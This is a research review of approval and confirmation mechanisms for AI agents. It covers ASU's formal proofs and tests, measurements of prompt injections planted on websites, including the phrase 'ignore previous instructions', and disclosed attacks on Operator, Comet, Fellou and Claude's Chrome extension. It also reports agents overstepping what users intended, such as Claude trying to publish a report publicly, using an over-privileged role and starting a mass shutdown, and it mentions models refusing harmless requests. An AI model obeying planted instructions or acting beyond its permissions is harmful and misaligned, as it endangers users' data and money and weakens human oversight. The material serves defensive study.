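Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to language models because some products now use a model instead of a person to approve actions. One model approved the first version because "The action matches the user's request exactly", and refused the second because the user had never asked for the extra recipient. A person could not have found the copy in the first version either, however carefully they read it.

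### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues break their test down into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover or reuse the user's approval | The agent answers its own request |
| Effect binding | Only the action whose digest the user's device signed can run | Approval for 50 pays out 500 |
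| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and works once | One gift becomes two |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the card from the action, except for one box labelled as the agent's text, and different actions always give different cards | The card omits the blind copy |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify what the user's device signed | Nobody can later prove what was approved |
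| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only actions that match what the user approved, apart from details the user left open within limits | Permission for similar gifts pays another charity |
| Flood resistance | The system limits requests, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after repeated refusals | The agent keeps asking until the user gives in |

Non-repudiation might not be in Ana's interest. It proves that her phone signed a particular action, but not that she saw or understood it, so the Bybit signatures would have passed this test too.

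Standing permissions save the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but they make a careless approval more harmful. In one of the team's simulations, an agent tried to use a permission for status emails to write to a new recipient. Offering such permissions cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with an approver who read the important details, because the permission didn't cover the new address. With an approver who sometimes approved without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap could also approve later emails.

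### What the formal proof assumes

The team checked the design with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property for any number of sessions or looks for an attack that breaks it. In their model, the agent is entirely hostile and chooses every action and every word of explanation. Tamarin proved that ASU runs only what the user approved, and that no approval works twice. It also found the expected attacks on weaker designs. The guarantee that the user approved what ran depends on three assumptions:

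- The user decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user's own device can register the first passkey in their name. Otherwise, the agent could register one and approve its own requests.
- The page that shows the card is honest, so the card on the screen matches what the phone signs.

When the team removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The third assumption failed in the Bybit theft. A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so an attacker who took over the gateway's page could show the user one card and have them sign for another. ASU keeps that page out of the agent's reach, but users still have to trust whoever runs the gateway, as Bybit's signers trusted Safe{Wallet}.

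The first assumption is about human behaviour, so a proof can't settle it. In the experiments on confirmation dialogs, many people approved without reading. The proof still guarantees that the phone signed the action that ran, so the record would be accurate even if the user misunderstood what they approved.

### Tests without human subjects

The team tested ASU without human participants, using language models and simple simulated approvers, whose error rates it had to assume. The results show what each part of the design makes possible, but they don't measure how many attacks a real user would catch.

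Effect binding produced the clearest results. Four kinds of attack change or reuse an approval after the user gives it. They succeeded every time against approvals that weren't tied to a particular action, and never against ASU. This result is expected from the design and doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is.

To test trusted rendering, the team used 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent always claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

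| Simulated approver | Agent writes the request | Card drawn from the action, with the agent's explanation | Same card, without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole card with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions the gateway's policy allowed without asking. The approver in the first row knows in advance what the correct card should look like, so it is better than any person could be. The approver in the second row ignores the trusted part of the card. Real users probably fall in between, which is a good reason to hide the explanation or leave it out.

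The team also tested a card that showed only the amount and payee, as dynamic linking requires. When the approver checked only the important details and sometimes missed one, 20% of attacks succeeded with this card, compared with 6% with the full card. Emails account for much of the difference, because an attacker can do harm by altering the text or adding a recipient without changing any amount.

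### Language models as approvers

The 15 language models, from nine companies, each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. When they read only the agent's description, they caught 30% of the attacks. With the card, they caught 98%, and the worst model caught 90%. Unlike the trusting simulated approver, they did about equally well whether or not the card included the agent's explanation.

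The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used dummy text such as "report placeholder" in place of real content, and the models objected to sending a placeholder when the user had asked for a report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Real emails wouldn't contain such text, but they would contain other details that look strange to someone who didn't write them, so the rate in real use may be higher than 2%.

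With the card, the models caught the smallest share of attacks, 88%, when a detail was replaced with a similar one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The card showed the altered number accurately, but the approver still had to compare it with the right one. A harness could do that comparison itself whenever the user has typed the number or address.

### Flooding and the second device

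A compromised agent can also send many harmful requests and wait for the user to make a mistake. In the team's simulation, this always worked when nothing limited the number of requests. With ASU's limits, it still worked 45% to 60% of the time. A rough calculation shows why the limits help so little. If an approver misses 20% of harmful requests, and the system locks the agent out after three refusals, the attacker's chance of success is

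1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Locking the agent out after the first refusal would reduce this to 20%, but it would also stop the agent's work whenever the user declined something harmless. Blocking dangerous actions automatically, before they reach the user, seems more promising than refining the limits.

The second device made no measurable difference. The team compared ASU with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer and didn't ask the phone for a signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the computer-only version didn't offer standing permissions. But the tests never let the attacker alter the computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help. The team instead justifies the phone by arguing that it stays trustworthy if the computer is compromised and leaves a record that outsiders can check.

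The Bybit case also suggests that a separate device adds protection only if it shows the action in a form its owner can read. The phone in ASU gets its card from the gateway, so it helps against a compromised computer but not against a compromised gateway.

### Web forms

ASU suits actions with clearly labelled details, such as an email with a recipient and a subject. A browser agent's action is often just a click, and its standard form might be "click e10". An approval card generated from that would match the action exactly, but it would be useless to a user who can't tell what "e10" refers to.

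*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser that works out what a click will do. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the form's contents, including hidden fields, and extracts details such as the destination, recipient and amount. The browser shows these on a card in its own interface, where the page can't cover or restyle them. When the form is sent, the browser checks the recipient and amount again and cancels the action if either has changed.

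The team tested this on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, with several language models as the agent. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no confirmation, and an ordinary confirmation based on the button's label lowered that only to 72%. With the card, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The approver was again simulated, and it refused every action that the software had marked as risky. The result therefore shows that the software recognized the attacks in this small set, but it doesn't show that people would have refused them.

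On Ana's form, the card would show the amount, 50. The published rules treat any field named "address" as a recipient, so her home address would appear under the wrong heading, though she might notice it. The rules don't cover how often a payment repeats, so the card could leave out "monthly". The final check would also miss a change from a single gift to a monthly one, because the recipient and amount would stay the same.

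The browser could bind her approval to every value in the form, but the card would then have to list them all, including the session token, or leave some out. As with Gyrus, nobody has written rules for most forms, so the software would have to guess which values matter. A legitimate page whose script adjusts a value during submission would also cause a false alarm.

### Accurate cards and forbidden results

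An approval card can describe an action exactly without showing that the action is forbidden. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, binding the approval to the action would only guarantee that the auditor receives the exact file the user approved, including the raw rows.

Their experiment also gives some idea of how people, rather than simulated approvers, respond to an accurate request. In some scenarios the violation was visible in the request itself, such as a recipient the user had prohibited. People who saw the exact details, their own instructions and the full log still approved 10 of 40 such requests. When the consequence was also stated, they approved 7 of 40. The language models in the ASU tests missed about 2% of attacks when given an accurate card. The tasks differed and the human samples were small, but the gap is a reason not to treat the models' 98% detection rate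 as an estimate for people.

Stating the consequence also gives users something new to trust. If the monitor that supplies the statement has failed to track where a file came from, a confident but wrong statement could persuade someone who would have been suspicious of the raw details. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement to its evidence and showing any gaps in that evidence. They have not yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

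## Incidents and usage data from deployed agents

Most of the evidence on agents and approvals comes from tests in which researchers chose the pages, the tasks and the attacks. Evidence from real use is less complete. A scan of the web can count hidden instructions but not the agents that followed them. Security researchers usually demonstrate flaws on their own accounts, and many of them work for companies that sell a defence or a rival browser. Companies that run agents know how often people approve requests, but they choose which figures to release. None of these sources shows what share of agent sessions harmed a user.

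### Instructions planted on real websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often websites contain instructions for AI systems. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They also took cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real instructions.

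In Common Crawl, the instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one every three or four years. Real agents might see them less often, because they don't visit pages at random and the most popular sites had lower rates. But the count is also incomplete. The search covered only known phrases in text, so it missed instructions in pictures and most of those in other languages, and it also missed pages that show their instructions only to agents.

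The team counted instructions as invisible without further tests if they were in places that browsers never draw, such as comments in a page's code. For text in ordinary page elements, they opened each page in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds and checked the text's size, contrast and position, and whether anything covered it.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers (technical data sent before the page) | 7,887 | 51% |
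| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Page element, hidden | 2,703 | 18% |
| Page element, visible | 236 | 2% |
| Page element, but text or page gone by January | 1,669 | 11% |

The first four rows make up the 70% that no visitor could see on the page. Adding the hidden page elements brings the invisible share to about 87%. However, the strict test for hidden elements counted text as hidden if its contrast was below 4.5. Chrome allows 3 for its permission buttons, and many people can read text between those values. Another category covered text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor might reach by scrolling.

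Half of the instructions are in HTTP headers, which would never reach a typical browser agent because they do not appear in the screenshot, the DOM or the accessibility tree. These instructions are aimed at programs that collect pages in bulk. Comments and most structured data are in the DOM, so an agent that reads the full DOM would receive them.

Most of the instructions also weren't attacks on an agent's user. Site operators had placed 78% of them on their own sites. The most common instruction, with 3,504 copies, was to return random numbers. More than half of the instructions were meant to spoil an AI system's output. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were requests for secrets. Hidden text is therefore good evidence that someone is addressing a machine, but it doesn't reliably show that they mean to harm the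 person using it.

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages in four formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in only 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, but 1.1% for both HTML and the kind of page snapshot that Playwright produces for agents. They suggest that markup helps because it keeps clues that the text was hidden, which plain text loses. The models had no tools in this test, so it doesn't show what an agent would have done.

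The instructions often stay online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained them in that copy. A Google study cited by Khodayari and colleagues found a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Sites that ask agents for money

By July 2026, some planted instructions had a more plainly criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In the first, a site posing as the documentation for a Python library told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed them to pay a cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, a copy of the cryptocurrency service DeBank's site told agents to treat the copy as the authoritative site and rank it first.

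Both sites put instructions in structured data or in text that styling had moved off the screen. The attackers had also pushed the sites up in search results. An agent looking for help with an error is likely to open highly ranked pages, which is one reason the rate of 8 pages in a million is a poor measure of an agent's actual risk.

Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and 4 of them made the payment. Two models classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no genuine site to compare it with. Mascellino mentions no agent outside Zscaler's tests that paid, and Zscaler sells protection against such attacks. The first site also tried to cheat human developers. Even a person who saw every step might approve a $3 charge for a licence key, because it is plausible.

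### Flaws in released products

Security researchers have found several ways to make released agents act against their users. In February 2025, Johann Rehberger published an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. According to Willison (2025), in *3 posts tagged “openai-operator”*, Operator's instructions told it to ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps. Rehberger found that typing into a text box rarely triggered a confirmation.

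He used text on a public web page to get Operator to copy a private email address from a logged-in account. Operator then entered the address into an ordinary text box on a page he controlled, which sent the text to his server as it was typed, without needing a button press. Every page and text box involved was visible on the screen. He had told OpenAI about the problem about three weeks before publishing. The demonstrations worked reliably until about a week before publication and then stopped working, but OpenAI hadn't told him what it had changed.

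Brave's researchers discovered their first attack on Comet in July 2025 and reported it to Perplexity. In the demonstration Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, the attacker's instructions were in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until the reader clicks on it. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet collected the user's email address and a login code from their mailbox and posted both in a public reply, which was enough for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib list white text and HTML comments, which later accounts mention, only as possible places to hide instructions.

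Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing after that showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Chaikin and Sahib acknowledge that Brave was building a competing agent at the time.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes two more cases. Comet followed instructions written in faint blue text on a yellow background when a user took a screenshot of the text and asked a question. Fellou, another AI browser, resisted some hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that a user had only asked it to open. The published timeline records no fix for either.

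In March 2026, Koi, a company that sells monitoring software for browser extensions, disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension, which had more than 3 million users. The extension accepted prompts from any page under Anthropic's claude.ai address. One of those pages belonged to another company's bot-detection software, and an old version of that software had a weakness. A hostile site could load it in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude a prompt, which the extension treated as if the user had typed it. The user didn't need to click anything. Anthropic fixed the extension on 15 January 2026, less than three weeks after Koi reported the flaw, and the other company fixed its software on 19 February.

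None of these reports mentions a victim. They show what an attacker could have done, and this table gives a judgement on what might have stopped it:

| Case | Agent may use only visible controls | User watches | User approves the exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator types an email address | No, the box was in view | Only before the typing starts | Only if typing private data needs approval |
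| Comet posts a login code | No, it could use visible controls throughout | Probably, since a summary doesn't require opening the mailbox | Probably, since the card would show the code in a public reply |
| Comet reads faint text | No, the text affects the choice of action | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |
| Fellou obeys visible text | No, for the same reason | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |
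| Site prompts Claude from a hidden frame | No, Claude didn't act through the frame | Not if Claude works in a background tab | Probably, since the user had asked for nothing |
| Coding agent buys a $3 key | No, it could pay without hidden controls | Uncertain, since the purchase looks like part of the repair | Only if the user doubts the key |

A rule limited to the agent's actions would have stopped none of these incidents. Filtering what the agent reads would have been more useful against the Reddit comment, the faint text and the off-screen text, but it would not have helped with Fellou or Operator, which followed text that anyone could read.

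But these cases are a biased sample, because the researchers were looking for ways to take over an agent, and a successful takeover makes a striking demonstration. If an agent puts Ana's address in an off-page field by mistake, Ana may never find out, and researchers have nothing striking to show. A visibility rule could prevent many such mistakes, but a list of incidents wouldn't show that benefit.

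Claude's hidden frame also exposes a weakness in automated checks that compare an action with the user's request. Here the user had not made the request, but such a check might still have passed Claude's action because it matched the request exactly. A user looking at an approval card would know they hadn't asked for it. The check can be reliable only if the harness can identify which words came from the user.

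Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open a mailbox and send messages to summarize a discussion. A simpler measure would have been for Comet's summary button to start an agent with no power to act. The user would then not have needed to watch the agent, because the instructions in the comment could at worst have spoiled the summary.

### How people use approval prompts at work

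In Anthropic's data on everyday use of Claude Code, developers approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

A plan gives a developer more to object to than a permission request does, because it comes before the work starts and describes the approach in terms of the task, while a permission request may show one shell command out of hundreds. But plans may also be wrong more often than commands, and a developer who rejects one may simply want a different design. The 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

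Many developers have set their agents to ask for approval less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets the agent run shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, while another 43% allow a programming language such as Python to run freely. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

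Participants in Yan's simulated day of errands set most of their rules to "ask", but developers who have answered thousands of requests seem to want to be asked less. The share of developers with their own rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out much of what Claude Code does, because these sessions and rules generate few requests.

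### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions in which people approved actions with sessions in auto mode, where a classifier checks them. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale and included damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

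These shares cover only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. They therefore don't measure how often sessions go wrong overall. A model graded the harm and how clearly the user had asked for it. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who used it had chosen it and may have worked differently from other users.

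The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose, purely as an example, that its systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, because auto mode sessions run longer. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, the number with serious harm would be:

manual: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.063 ≈ 6

auto mode: 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.024 ≈ 7

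Auto mode would then be slightly worse per session, even though its rate among flagged sessions is less than half as high. If the systems flagged both kinds of session equally often, auto mode would be much better. The controlled experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence for the classifier because it compared people and software on the same commands.

The 6.3% figure shows that having a person approve actions didn't prevent all serious harm, but not how each harmful action got through. The user may have approved the command without understanding it, or an earlier rule may have let it run.

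### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps a week later, on the same plans. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automated review mode.

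In auto mode, users see far fewer approval requests. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has good reason to pay attention, because the session has already gone badly, but they may have seen little of what led up to that point.

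Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped while its own staff were using Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. In the third, Claude began a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic picked these examples to support its new default and doesn't say how many harmful actions the classifier let through. The examples suggest that ordinary tasks can lead to serious errors even when no attacker is involved.

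### What developers say about their own decisions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. The team interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
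|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Nearly half of the survey respondents say they read permission requests carefully, while Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. These figures are compatible if most requests are harmless. But people tend to overrate their own care, and the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The respondents also came from the researchers' contacts and social media, so they may be more interested in permissions than most developers.

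The interviews help explain why attention fades. One participant said that reading every request was exhausting. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring as similar requests kept arriving. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants. A harness that learned from such clicks could start automatically allowing actions that the user had approved only out of fatigue.

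Of the 107 people, 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of their computer. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than change anything. That distinction is less useful to Ana than it sounds, because an agent that has read her address can disclose it in the next form it fills in.

One interviewee said he refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Auto mode creates a similar uncertainty whenever Claude looks for another way to proceed after an action is blocked. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, a user who refuses access to a password file could also forbid anything else that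 requires the password.

Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The agent had permission to change them, but he hadn't intended it to. That may be why 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly which files and data it had accessed.

### Actions without a visible control

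WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, could let agents use a website without pressing its buttons. It lets the website offer its functions to agents as "tools", each with a name, a description and a list of the values it needs. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* gives the example of booking a consultation. The agent calls a tool named *bookSlot* and supplies the date, time, name and email address, instead of finding a day in a calendar and pressing a button. The browser passes the call to the page, whose code makes the booking with the user's login.

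*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, states that it isn't a W3C standard or on the way to becoming one. Even so, Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. By 5 November, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, the desktop version of ChatGPT supported it and Chrome and Edge were running public trials, while Firefox and Safari hadn't decided whether to support it. The details are still changing, and Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, lists several functions that the group removed or replaced within months.

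Suppose Ana's charity offers a tool called *donate*, which takes an amount, a frequency and a name. Her agent calls it with "50", "monthly" and "Ana". It ticks no box and presses no button, so a visibility check has nothing to examine. WebMCP needs an open tab or similar window to run the page's code, according to Google's overview (2026), but the page doesn't have to display the word "monthly".

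The overview also describes a second version, in which a site adds labels to an ordinary form so that agents can use it as a tool. A visibility rule could still work there if the browser filled in the form with the agent's values and checked that they were on the screen before submitting it.

For tools without a form, the user's protection depends on confirmation. Google (2026) advises website developers to mark tools that do something significant or hard to undo, such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. Developers can also mark a tool as read-only or warn that its results may contain text from strangers. Google (2026) separately advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless the site indicates otherwise, and to ask for confirmation "as needed". It also suggests having a second model compare each call with the user's instructions.

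Neither document specifies what a confirmation should show, and Google notes that how to manage consent is still under discussion. The draft has included a function that lets a page ask for the user's input while a tool is running. W3C's *11 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026) record a June proposal to replace that function, as part of work on involving users in programs other than browsers.

Much also depends on the site's honesty. A dishonest charity could mark *donate* as read-only, and an agent that trusted the label might donate without asking Ana. InContext had the same limitation because it let sites mark their own sensitive buttons. A browser could ignore the label whenever a call includes money or personal data, but it would have to recognize these from names and values the site chose.

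WebMCP makes approval requests easier to write. A call with an amount of 50 and a frequency of "monthly" contains what Ana needs to know, whereas "click e10" doesn't. Trusted code could show her those values on a card and make her approval valid only for them. The page would then receive exactly what she had approved, but its own code would still determine what happened next.

The tool's description is also a risk because the agent reads it and Ana normally doesn't. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides, Victor Huang (2025) warned that a site could hide instructions there. A less obvious trick would be to describe "monthly" as the month in which the charity takes a single payment. The agent could then choose "monthly" by mistake, and the card shown to Ana would need to state the actual charge, since the word alone could mislead her too.
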